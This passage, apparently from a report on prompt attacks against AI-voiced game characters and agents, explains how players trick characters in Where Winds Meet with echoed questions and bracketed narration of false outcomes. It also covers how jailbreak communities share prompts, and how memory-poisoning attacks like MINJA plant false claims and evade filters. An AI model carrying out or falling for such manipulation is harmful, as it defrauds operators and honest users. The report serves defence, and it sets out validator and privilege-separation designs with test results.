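The attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios here, whereas 2.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against it within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's tracker. The larger budget, the harmless targets and the stronger attacker may all have contributed to the difference. The attacker's strength certainly mattered, since the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios within 150 tries. It broke 8 per cent once it could see the defending model's reasoning. A game that explains every refusal may give attackers similar information, although honest players need those explanations.

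The study tested the Gemini models without the filters and other protections that Google normally adds, so a complete product should resist attacks better. In a smaller test with those protections on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 office scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries.

### Will better models make the problem small?

The figures give some support to the view that defences will improve. Each of the newer Gemini models in the study resisted more attacks than the one before, and fewer than half as many attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 as against its predecessor. Developers have also automated the search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, so that it could fix their weaknesses before release. OpenAI adds that its latest models already do so well on common robustness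 tests that the tests are no longer informative.

But a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack, and concluded that the developer's training methods matter more. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are among the strongest open-weight models, which a studio can run on its own machines, but the swarm broke at least 95 per cent of their scenarios within 150 tries. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a studio that chooses one for its price or lively dialogue may get very little resistance.

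Attackers can use better models too. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, replacing the attacking model with Gemini 4 Argon raised the share of scenarios broken within 150 tries from 27 to 66 per cent. It is hard to predict from one set of models whether defenders will stay ahead, and developers have been cautious about promising it. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune and that the company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

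That may be enough for a solo game, where few players will send 150 messages to gain a point of Musicality. It is less reassuring where a single successful attack loses a lot of money. Freysa's players sent 482 messages in total, more than the 320 tries the swarm used to break a third of its targets against the most resistant model in the study.

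## How are exploits found, and how do they spread?

Even a model that refuses nearly every dishonest request can fail quickly in a popular game, because so many people are making requests. The earlier calculation for one player's repeated attempts also applies to a crowd. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and more than 99.9 per cent after 10,000. The studio's own testers are unlikely to find the weakness first, because if they make 200 attempts, they have an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing.

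Soon after its release, *Where Winds Meet* had about 190,000 people playing at once on the PC store Steam, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. If one in a hundred of them had tried an exploit once, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 85 per cent. The international release has had 15 million players in total, according to The World of Chinese (2026). If one in a hundred of those players made one attempt each, a trick that works once in 100,000 tries would have a 78 per cent chance of working at least once.

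Real attempts are not independent, partly because they all target the same system. Suppose a design has a 50 per cent chance of containing the kind of weakness players are looking for, and that if it does, each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success. A single attempt still has a 0.1 per cent chance on average, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is now only about 50 per cent. When many players are trying, a developer therefore gains far more by removing a weakness than by making it harder to exploit.

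Players also learn from each other's failures, such as a post saying that a character nearly gave in, and this makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In an invented example, if each attempt's chance of success starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every hundred failures, the chance of a success within 1,000 attempts is 99.6 per cent. It would be 63 per cent if the chance per attempt stayed at 0.1 per cent. The AI attackers in the study by Kurakin and colleagues similarly shared notes and looked at the best attempts so far.

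### From a Reddit thread to the games press

The press had described the full method for tricking characters in *Where Winds Meet* within eleven days of the game's release. Everstone Studio had announced a launch on 14 November 2025 in PlayStation Blog's *Where Winds Meet* (2025). By 21 November, GamingBolt had reported that the right phrases could convince some characters to complete quests for players. On 25 November, Kicevski described both the echoed questions and the bracketed stage directions in *Where Winds Meet players are literally confusing AI NPCs into giving rewards* (2025), and credited the echoed questions to a post by a Reddit user called Hakkix.

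The date of Hakkix's post is harder to establish. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* says the trick had been circulating on Reddit "over the past day", but the article is undated. PCGamesN's article, which several other outlets credit, is also undated. It had probably appeared by 25 November, because Kicevski's article also uses its example of a buried treasure chest. Norton followed on 1 December, and Kotaku updated its article on 3 December. The phone version came out on 12 December, so its players could have read about both tricks before installing the game.

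More than one player may have discovered these tricks. PCGamesN traces both to a single thread, but GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* shows posts from two Reddit forums, one for each trick. The game had also been out since around January 2025 in China, where it gained 30 million players in two months, according to The World of Chinese. Players there may have found similar tricks earlier, if the characters worked the same way.

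The story changed as outlets repeated it. PCGamesN gave the treasure chest as a hypothetical example of a character's request. In GosuGamers' version, a character asks for it and the echo works. This may partly explain why the reports disagree about whether the tasks involve fetching real objects. Outlook Respawn's *Where Winds Meet AI Exploit Lets Players Skip Quests* calls the rewards "high-value", although reports that describe the gifts in detail call them minor. Press coverage is good evidence that a trick existed and that many people heard of it, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

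### Why these exploits travel well

Exploits of ordinary game code often require precise timing, an exact sequence of actions or a modified copy of the game. The *Where Winds Meet* tricks need no extra software, and a player can explain either in one sentence. Kicevski calls them easy to replicate and notes that players exploit patterns of conversation without breaking the game's code.

The bracketed trick also works when reworded. Players used it to claim that they had solved a riddle, to bring missing relatives into the scene and, in a case that PCGamesN mentions, to hand over an imaginary cat. These messages all narrate an outcome as though it had already happened, but they share no phrase, so a filter that blocked the wording of one would miss the others. Everstone could forbid brackets, but honest players could then no longer describe gestures the way the characters do, and a dishonest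 player could try the same narration without brackets.

A copied message doesn't always work, because a model can respond differently to the same words. That makes little difference to a player who can restart the conversation. If the message works one time in three and the tries are independent, the player has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

### How communities share jailbreaks

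Researchers have studied how jailbreaks spread more closely than how game exploits do. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tracked families of similar jailbreak prompts across online platforms. These families usually appeared first on Reddit or on Discord, a chat service with many private communities. They tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared. From September 2023, more families started on websites, some of which combined prompts with a model and offered the result as a service.

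Families that began on Discord took longer to spread. One, Anarchy, took 142 days to reach Reddit and 109 to reach websites. Comments beside the prompts suggest that the delay was deliberate, since people had asked others not to post the prompts publicly in case somebody noticed.

Other communities made successful prompts easy to find. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024 and published prompts uploaded by users after a brief check. Logged-in users voted a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't, and the site listed the prompts with the most net votes first. Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working could fall in the ranking.

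Most shared prompts rarely work. *PrompTrend* (2025) collected jailbreaks from several platforms and tested them on models. Discord was the source of 42.9 per cent of the jailbreaks that the researchers saw for the first time. The success rate was 2.8 per cent for prompts from Discord, 2.1 per cent for Reddit and 1.3 per cent for GitHub. An attacker can still succeed by trying many prompts. If each prompt had an independent 2.8 per cent chance, 25 prompts would give a 51 per cent chance of at least one success and 100 would give 94 per cent. The true figures are probably lower, because many shared prompts are variants of each other and fail together.

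These studies concern jailbreaks of general chatbots, so their delays and success rates may not apply to games, but the secrecy around Anarchy is still relevant. Players of *Where Winds Meet* had little reason to hide their tricks, because the rewards were small and the conversations were funny. A player who could get a merchant to hand over goods that sell for real money would have good reason to keep quiet, to avoid a fix and keep out competing sellers. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent amusing exploits relative to profitable ones.

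### A false claim in a character's memory

An exploit can also spread through the program itself. If a player falsely tells the gatekeeper that he serves the captain, the claim normally disappears when the conversation ends. But many developers want characters to remember people, so the program saves notes from each conversation and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. If a note records that the player serves the captain, rather than that he said he does, his lie enters later prompts as fact.

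*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, describes the process with two equations:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ) and *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

*M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, which starts out empty. *τ*ₜ is the full record of the session, and *U* is the program's method of turning that record into memory, such as extracting facts or merging them with older ones. At the start of a session, the retrieval method *ρ* uses the user's prompt *x*ₜ to select the saved material *c*ₜ that the model will receive. In the gatekeeper's case, the lie is part of *τ*₁. If *U* keeps it, it is in *M*₁, and *ρ* can select it in the second session. The gatekeeper may then greet the player as the captain's man. That greeting becomes part of *τ*₂, and the program may save it as further evidence for the lie.

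In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker is a third party who plants text in something that an honest user's agent reads. A game can have a similar arrangement if a character serves many players from one shared memory. A player who plants a lie in that memory is a third party to everyone who talks to the character afterwards.

Researchers call such attacks memory poisoning. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) examines an earlier attack, MINJA, in which the attacker only needs to send queries. MINJA's developers reported that over 95 per cent of injections got into memory across all the agents and datasets they tested, and that the attacks achieved their aim in over 70 per cent of cases on most datasets. The later paper notes that these results come largely from idealised settings, so they indicate what is possible more than what a player could expect to achieve in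 a busy game.

MINJA also evaded Llama Guard, the content filter discussed above, and attempts to clean the memory. Its developers attribute this to the attack's messages, which contain plausible reasoning and look harmless in context. For instance, a request to look up one database reference in place of another could be a legitimate task. Game developers face the same difficulty with a player who claims to serve the captain.

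Several later studies examine attacks on more selective memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, for needing the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a program could prevent by deleting duplicates. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that programs which save only important facts often defeat crude attacks too. They discard text that seems unimportant and store unrelated pieces separately, which can split a harmful instruction from the phrase meant to trigger it. The paper presents an attack designed to survive this selection and reports that the attack still works when a defence paraphrases the text.

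A player may not need anything so elaborate. Selective memory works against strange instructions because they don't resemble what the program selects, but a character's memory is supposed to keep a player's claims about his job or friends. Deleting duplicates doesn't help either, because the player only has to make the claim once.

Developers could make characters remember less, but this would make the game somewhat worse. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more freely improved agents' performance on long tasks but also gave attackers more opportunities. Existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered memory poisoning, perhaps partly because its effects can be delayed. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks whose effects appear only in a later session, where the saved text can influence how the agent uses its tools.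 A judge model that examines each conversation separately might miss such an attack, because the claim seems harmless in one conversation and the decision based on the character's notes seems reasonable in a later one.

### From one character to the next

A false claim can spread further if characters talk to each other or share notes. Suppose each character who believes a rumour repeats it to three others, and each of them believes it with probability *q*. On average, each believer then produces 3*q* new believers. If *q* is 0.5, the number of new believers grows by half at each step until the rumour runs out of new characters. If *q* is 0.3, the rumour eventually dies out, but it still reaches about ten characters on average, counting the first. A modest reduction in *q* can therefore keep a false claim from spreading widely, and so can a rule that characters may pass on only what the program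 has confirmed.

The best documented case of a deception spreading outside a laboratory is the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine, where forged board minutes passed from the shopkeeping agent to its manager, and customers who had no part in the deception could also get free goods. The press reports on *Where Winds Meet* and RyzaChat describe nothing similar. In *Where Winds Meet*, a player who makes a false claim keeps the resulting friendship rank and continues to receive gifts, but the rank is an ordinary stored value, and the reports give no sign that one player's lies affect another player's conversations. This kind of contamination is a plausible risk for live games, but there is no clear public example of it.

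### When players can trade the proceeds

An exploit does more harm if players can trade what they gain from it. Long before online games used language models, faults in them let players duplicate items or money. In November 2021, a fault in Amazon's online role-playing game *New World* let players duplicate gold. Amazon temporarily switched off transfers of wealth between players, including direct trades and the trading posts where players sell goods to each other. The fault was in ordinary code, so the case is only an analogy, but it shows how an exploit used by some players can interrupt the game for everyone.

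Duplication is so damaging because a cheater can also duplicate the copies. A player who starts with 1,000 coins and doubles them 14 times has more than 16 million. If all the honest players together hold 10 million, he can outbid them for anything on sale. Prices rise, so their savings buy less. The sellers who accept his coins have done nothing wrong. A merchant run by a language model could cause the same damage if a player could repeatedly persuade it that he had paid for goods when he hadn't. The damage would build up more slowly if the persuasion often failed or the merchant had little stock.

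### Patches, limits, rollbacks and bans

A correct patch to faulty code ends the exploit, but a patch to a prompt or filter usually only lowers *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If it halves *p* from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, 10,000 attempts still have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.001 per cent. Kicevski expected Everstone either to tighten the way its chatbots validate players' actions or to make more interactions depend on inventory checks and quest flags. Only the inventory checks and flags would stop the decision from depending on the conversation, and they work only for tasks that involve stored facts.

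A rate limit instead reduces *n*, the number of attempts. It works well against one determined player but poorly against a crowd, because 190,000 players limited to ten attempts a day could still make 1.9 million attempts daily. Players can also get around a personal limit by opening more accounts, which is easy in a free game such as *Where Winds Meet*. Limits are more useful after someone has discovered a trick, because they slow down everyone who copies it and give the operator time to react.

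Rollback restores the stored state from before the exploit. It works well for a private friendship rank, which the operator can lower without affecting anyone else. In a shared economy, other players may already have bought the false goods or accepted the false coins, so rollback also takes away honest earnings. If the operator can trace each item, it can remove only the false ones, though some buyers will lose things they paid for in good faith. If the operator corrects the balance but leaves the lie in a character's notes, the character may make the same mistake again. To remove the lie, the operator has to find every summary and every other character's notes that repeat it.

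Banning players is hard to do fairly when the exploit consists of talking to a character. Some players of *Where Winds Meet* used the brackets only after a character had given them impossible clues. The operator also has to distinguish cheating from role-play, which is easier when the forbidden result is an explicit reply. Zotomayor reports that examples of manipulated RyzaChat conversations had appeared across social media before the company issued its warning, and those posts presumably made the problem easier to notice. A company that punishes everyone who posts an exploit may see fewer posts without reducing the number of exploits, because players can move to private channels, as the people who shared Anarchy did. An operator that wants to hear about weaknesses early has some reason to treat players who report them, or post them as jokes, more leniently than players who quietly sell the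 proceeds.

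## How can the application keep authority over its own state?

Players were sending false reports to online games long before any game used a language model. The program on a player's computer, called the client, exchanges messages with the game operator's server. Players can alter the client on their own computers to report a million gold coins or a position behind a locked door. In *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)*, Gambetta advises developers to assume that players will try to cheat, and to run everything in the game on a central server.

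### The server decides and the client asks

An authoritative server accepts players' inputs but never trusts a client's version of the game state, according to *Security Model*, part of the documentation for the networking library PurrNet. When a client sends a request to move left, the server works out the new position itself. It accepts inputs for a character only from the player who owns that character. Developers can add code that trims impossible values or ignores inputs that make no sense, such as a jump by a character already in the air.

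*Server authoritative vs client authoritative*, a page by Metaplay, which sells game server software, gives the example of a player buying a sword. When the player taps the buy button, the client sends the request, and the server checks its own record of the player's gold and the shop's stock. The player gains nothing by editing the gold figure on their own computer, because the server never uses that figure.

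A player's typed claim to have paid can be a false report of the same kind. A model that accepts the claim may repeat it in a tool call, so the program should treat the model's output like a message from a client, even if the model runs on the operator's own server. Unity's *dealing with latency*, from the documentation of a widely used game engine, describes a similar risk in ordinary code. Only the server can write to certain shared variables, but clients can still ask it to run functions, so developers have to add validation code to those functions. The document also warns that if one player's computer acts as the server, that player can still cheat. A validator that protects important state therefore has to run on a machine the player doesn't control.

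### A check that nobody can bypass

Computer security has an older and more general version of this rule. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force considered what would happen if people with different security clearances shared one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explains that a barrier around the system doesn't help against a malicious user who already has legitimate access. The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what the user may do. The list can be thought of as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell holds the permitted operations, such as reading or writing.

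Anderson requires that the mechanism doing this checking be tamperproof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but that check stopped whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system itself couldn't serve as the mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely, and attackers had repeatedly broken into it.

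A language model that decides alone whether to hand over a sword has similar faults. A player's message can change its behaviour, and nobody can test every message a player might write. A validator of a few dozen lines can meet all three requirements if every change to the state passes through it. If a studio validates sales but also gives the model a debugging tool that creates items, a player only has to get the model to use that tool instead.

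Anderson also doubted the value of hiring experts to break into a system, because if they fail, its security is still unknown. Likewise, surviving a few hundred attacks doesn't show that a model is secure. A developer can, however, check every case that a short validator's code distinguishes.

Current guidance for developers applies the old principle to models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the systems receiving a model's requests decide themselves whether to allow each one. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* similarly recommends that these systems check the requester's identity and permissions, and the values in every request the model triggers.

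### Plan, diff, validate, apply

*Orchestrated Reality* describes a game engine that follows both rules. It stores each town, character, quest and player profile as a JSON document, and these documents together form the state. A turn has four steps, which the paper calls plan, diff, validate and apply.

In the planning step, the program selects the part of the state relevant to the player's request and puts it in the model's input. In the paper's example, a player in a town square wants to enter a tavern, so the input includes the player's position and two characters nearby. In the diff step, the model returns narration and a list of proposed changes, each with the part of the state to change, an operation and a value. In this example, the only proposed change sets the player's position to the tavern.

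In the validation step, each proposed change *δ* has to pass three tests:

Valid(*δ*) = SchemaOK(*δ*) ∧ PermOK(*δ*, *c*) ∧ RuleOK(*δ*, *R*).

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a change that fails any test is invalid. The schema lists the fields and the type of value each can hold. If the field for a player's gold holds a number, a change that sets it to "plenty" fails. The permission test checks that the change affects only *c*, the parts of the state that the proposer may alter. A player may alter his own position, for example. The rule test applies the game's rules, *R*. Walking into a public tavern requires no skill check, so this change passes, but a rule for a locked room could require a key in the stored inventory.

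Finally, the program writes the accepted changes to the state. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the stored data that identifies that version of the state.

Only one component, the world-agent, writes to the state. Other components, such as a specialist model that referees combat, send it proposals. Each has a list of the parts of the state it may read and write, and access to anything else is denied. The world-agent combines each turn's proposals into one update, and if any part of the write fails, none of the update takes effect.

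A single writer is especially useful with language models because they are slow. Mian and colleagues point out that a model may take several seconds to reply, while engines such as Unity need results immediately, so developers have to keep the game running in the meantime. Suppose a player with 100 gold asks two merchants for a 100-gold item at the same moment. Both models receive a balance of 100 and propose a sale. Checking each proposal against the balance in the model's input would let both sales through. If a single writer instead handles the proposals in turn and checks the current balance each time, the second sale fails.

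Checking after the model has replied also makes it easier to find the relevant facts. An open-world character may depend on hundreds of stored facts, and Mian and colleagues note that a program can select the right ones only if it already knows what the player is trying to do, which the model has to work out. By the time the validator runs, the model has proposed a specific action, such as opening a particular gate, and the code can look up the rule for that gate.

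After each update, the world-agent adds an entry to an event log, recording the turn, the actor, the kind of action, the changes and the hashes of the state before and after. An operator can replay the log from the beginning to recover any earlier state. In a shared economy, the operator can also use the log to trace a false item through its later owners, which makes the selective rollback described in the previous section more practical. The log limits how long the damage from an exploit lasts, but it doesn't prevent the exploit.

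A developer who copies this design for a game with an economy would need to change some details. The paper defines the new state as

*s*ₜ₊₁ = Apply(*s*ₜ, {*δᵢ* : Valid(*δᵢ*)}).

As written, the formula keeps the valid changes and drops the others. If the model proposes a sale as two changes, one that takes the player's gold and one that gives him the sword, the first can fail while the second succeeds. The program has to accept or reject the sale as a whole.

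The paper's example also includes the actor's name in the model's output. If the program took permissions from that field, a player who persuaded the model to name someone else would get that person's permissions, so the program should fill in the actor itself. The narration and the proposed changes come from the same model call, but nothing checks the narration, so the player may read that he has received a sword just before the validator rejects the change.

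*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) starts one step earlier by treating the player's typed command as a proposal too. A manager component responds by selecting a sequence of operations on the world. The sequence may be empty, in which case the command has no effect.

### An engine that keeps the secrets

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation to run the game Werewolf. Language models play all nine roles. Three are werewolves, who choose a victim each night, and the other six try to identify them and vote them out by day. One of the six, the seer, can secretly check a player's role each night. Players can lie in their speeches, but only the game engine stores the true roles.

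Before each player's decision, the program builds a separate input for that player. It contains the public events, the player's private observations, who is alive and which kinds of action are legal. The program converts this information to plain JSON, so the model receives no link to the engine's own data. A villager's model can't reveal who the werewolves are, because its input doesn't include that information. By contrast, the models in the study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues had all received the secret code along with an instruction not to reveal it.

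A detective game could protect a confession in the same way, by leaving it out of the input to the model playing the suspect until the stored state shows that the player has found the murder weapon. The player could not extract the confession through flattery before then, although the model might invent a false one.

After a model replies, the program's parser extracts the intended action, which must be one of eight kinds, such as speaking, voting or checking a role. A canonicalizer then puts the action into standard form and removes or rejects material that shouldn't enter the game, such as leaked roles. Next, a validator checks whether the action is legal for the player's role in the current phase. If parsing or validation fails, the program substitutes a safe legal action where possible and records the failure. The game engine applies only validated actions.

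In Werewolf, a werewolf can claim to be the seer, and the others may believe him, but he can't carry out the seer's nightly check. His speech affects the state only by changing how others vote, and the engine counts the votes. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) runs 22 games on one engine, including games of bargaining and shifting alliances, and computes every outcome from the rules. A developer who wants persuasion to matter could borrow this structure. For example, three models playing councillors could each vote on a player's petition, and code could count the votes and grant one fixed reward. Each model would control only its own vote.

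A hostile player who can get the model to produce unreadable output can trigger the substitute action at will. In a shop, the substitute should therefore leave the state unchanged, but some phases of Werewolf can't continue until somebody acts. The players in Gao and colleagues' study were models playing by the rules, not people trying to break the program, so the study is more useful as a description of the boundary than as a test of it.

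### A merchant, a sword and 100 gold

An invented example shows what the separation changes. A merchant voiced by a language model has 500 gold and one sword, which is listed at 100 gold and which he may sell for as little as 80. A player with 30 gold writes in brackets that he has counted out 100 coins and that the merchant has accepted them.

In the first version of the game, the model has a tool that adds items to a player's inventory, and its prompt includes an instruction to collect payment first. The model treats the bracketed text as a record of what has happened, so it calls the tool as if the player had paid. The program adds a sword to the player's inventory without deducting gold or changing the merchant's stock, so the player still has 30 gold and the game now contains two swords.

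A separate tool for taking payment wouldn't solve the problem. The model might not call it, because the player appears to have paid already. If the model did call it, the payment would fail because the player doesn't have enough gold, but the call that adds the sword could still succeed.

In the second version, the model can only propose a sale, by naming an item and a price. The program fills in the buyer from the player's login and the seller from the conversation. If *p* is the proposed price and *b* the player's stored balance, the validator accepts the sale when

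the sword is in stock, 80 ≤ *p* ≤ 100 and *b* ≥ *p*.

The proposal has no field for money already paid, so the model cannot include the claim in brackets. If the model treats the claim as true and proposes a sale at 100 gold, the validator rejects the sale because the balance is 30. If the model instead proposes a price of zero because the player has supposedly paid, the validator rejects that sale too, because the price is below the minimum.

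| | Player's gold | Player's swords | Merchant's gold | Merchant's swords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false claim | 30 | 0 | 500 | 1 |
| After it, if the model grants items | 30 | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| After it, if code controls the sale | 30 | 0 | 500 | 1 |

Suppose an honest player with 95 gold argues that the blade is scratched, and the model proposes 85. The validator accepts, and the program moves either both the gold and the sword or neither. The player ends with 10 gold and the sword, and the merchant with 585 gold. Their combined gold is 595 before and after the sale, because (*b* − *p*) + (*m* + *p*) = *b* + *m*, where *m* is the merchant's gold. A sale at any price leaves this total unchanged, so a player cannot create money by talking to the merchant.

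The model still sets the price between 80 and 100. A player who lies about the scratch can save at most 20 gold on a sword, which the developer can tolerate. But the limits have to fit the rest of the economy. If another shop buys swords at 90, a player who always bargains down to 80 earns 10 gold per sword for as long as the merchant has stock. The validator would correctly accept all of those sales, so the developer would have to raise the minimum price or lower what the other shop pays.

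After the program has accepted or rejected the sale, a second model call receives the result, such as a refusal because the player has only 30 gold, and turns it into the merchant's reply. This avoids the premature narration possible in *Orchestrated Reality*, but the second call can still produce a false sentence, especially if its input includes the player's brackets. The program can display the stored gold and inventory beside the dialogue so that the player sees what he really has. It should also write the merchant's notes about the sale from the event log, so that false dialogue doesn't get into the merchant's memory.

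The validator in this example reads an item, a price, a stock list and a balance, whereas a judge model like the one in Berlaimont and colleagues' game reads the player's own words, so the player can try to influence its output.

### Designs for agents that read other people's text

Much of the research on secure designs concerns indirect prompt injection, where the user is honest and the attack is in something the agent reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

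The simplest design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a few actions the developer has defined, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. It never sees the action's result, so text in the result can't influence it.

In a second design, the model fixes its plan in advance. When a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss, the model first commits to two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

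The dual-model design uses a privileged model, which has the tools and makes the plan but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. If the task is to find an address in a document, the quarantined model finds it and ordinary code stores it under a name such as VAR. The privileged model can order an email to VAR without seeing the address, and the code fills it in when it sends the email. A simpler variant, called map-reduce, uses a separate model for each document and restricts the answers, for example to yes or no. A malicious file can then cause a wrong answer about whether it is an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

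CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends the dual-model design. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, its model writes the plan as a program that can call tools and use unprivileged models to process untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) adds that CaMeL supports security policies and capabilities, which are permissions governing how the program can use data.

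*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows why this extension is useful. Suppose a quarantined model drafts a reply to an email and also has access to the user's private notes. An instruction hidden in the email can make the model quote the notes in its reply. The plan then sends the reply as intended, so the notes leak without any change to the tool calls. In CaMeL, the interpreter (the code that runs the program) attaches a tag to each piece of data, and the model cannot control these tags. If the interpreter tags the notes as private, it also tags any answer based on them as private, and a policy can stop the program from sending that answer to an outsider.

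Tags can miss information that leaks through the path a program takes. Suppose the program sends the number 1 if the quarantined model's answer is yes, and 0 if it is no. Neither number came from the private notes, so neither has a private tag, but the recipient learns the answer. Twenty such messages can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20). To prevent this, the interpreter also has to track which private facts determined the path the program took.

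*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) warns that this kind of tracking is easy to get wrong at the boundaries between parts of a system. It presents a small programming language in which every value carries a label, with security proofs checked by software. Such a proof can show that the labels spread correctly, but not that the developer labelled the right facts as private.

### When the user is the one lying

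Most of these designs assume that the user's request is honest. This is reasonable for an email assistant because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, the user already has full access to his own inbox and gains nothing by attacking his assistant. But a player might lie to the model to get a free sword. If the model bases its plan on the lie, the program will carry out the plan and give him the sword. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that fixing the plan in advance doesn't stop injections in the user's own message.

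| Design | What a planted text can still do | What a lying user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Nothing to the choice of action | Get any action on the list |
| Fixed plan | Change values such as an email's wording | Get a plan based on his lie |
| Two models | Falsify the quarantined model's answers | Persuade the privileged model |
| Program with tagged data | Falsify answers that the policy allows through | Get a program based on his lie, within the policy |
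| Removing the user's message before the reply | Influence the reply if it is in the looked-up data | Influence what the program looks up |
| Validator for every change | Cause changes that the rules permit | Cause changes that the rules permit |

The action selector works well against a dishonest user if he could safely choose every action on the list from a menu. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a furniture shop whose assistant can cancel orders and file returns, which customers can also do on the website. A customer might still try to return somebody else's order. The program can prevent this by asking him to log in, or by giving the model no access to other customers' data during his session. Anderson's reference monitor likewise assumes that the system has reliably identified each user. The agents that accepted forged board minutes in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom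 had no reliable way to identify their users.

Removing the user's message from later inputs also helps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to make it offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The program then deletes the customer's message, so the argument for a discount is no longer in the input when the model writes its reply from the query's result. In the merchant's shop, the same method would keep the false payment out of the final narration. Using it throughout would make haggling impossible, because the merchant couldn't respond to anything the player had said.

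The program can instead replace the message with a fixed set of fields. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this for a medical chatbot, which would record a patient's symptoms without free text, leaving no room for a hidden instruction. The form would still accept a false symptom. Likewise, an "amount paid" field would not protect the merchant if the model filled it in from the player's story.

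Tracking where data came from can deal with false statements if the developer applies it to the user's own words. The program would label everything derived from the conversation as the player's claim, and the rules for payment, ownership and rank would accept only values from the program's own records. The label should also stay on a character's saved notes. The gatekeeper could then greet a player as the captain's man because the player once said so, but the code would not open the gate on that basis.

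Labels can also keep secrets from the user. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that FIDES, an earlier system that tracks data this way, targets instructions hidden in tool results. The paper's own design adds a mandatory layer of code for cases where someone has persuaded the model to cooperate. It marks every private record from the start and tracks which records may have influenced an outgoing message. A checker then compares the message with those records, so it can catch a paraphrase that a filter looking only at the message would miss. However, the checker is itself a judge model that works from a prompt.

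This kind of tracking is awkward for a character who knows a secret. Once the model playing the murderer has been told that he is guilty, any line it writes might depend on that fact, so a cautious program would label all his dialogue as private. It would then have to block everything he says or leave each line to the checker. An engine can avoid this problem by keeping the secret out of the model's input until the player has earned it, as the one in Gao and colleagues' study could, but only if the model can play the character without knowing the secret.

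## Does separating the model from the state stop exploits, and at what cost?

If every sale has to pass a validator that requires at least 80 gold, no wording will get a player the sword for free. A developer can confirm this by reading the code, without running any attacks. Experiments are useful for other questions, such as how often real designs contain gaps and how much honest activity the rules prevent. Most of these experiments test agents that do office work, and there is much less evidence from games.

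### Agents that meet planted instructions

Several groups have tested CaMeL, a design in which a model writes its plan as a program before it reads any untrusted text. Most used AgentDojo, a simulated office with 97 ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and still completed a comparable share of the tasks.

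Later tests found similar results for stopping attacks but different results for completing ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) each present a rival design and test CaMeL for comparison. *Kairos* also tests Progent, a gate that limits an agent's tool calls to those that the user's request seems to need. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and used a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks to measure how much ordinary work was lost.

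| Study | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| *Kairos*, two agent models | 0.2% and 0.4% | 38% and 40% | 78% and 82% with Progent |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer than without CaMeL | 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL |

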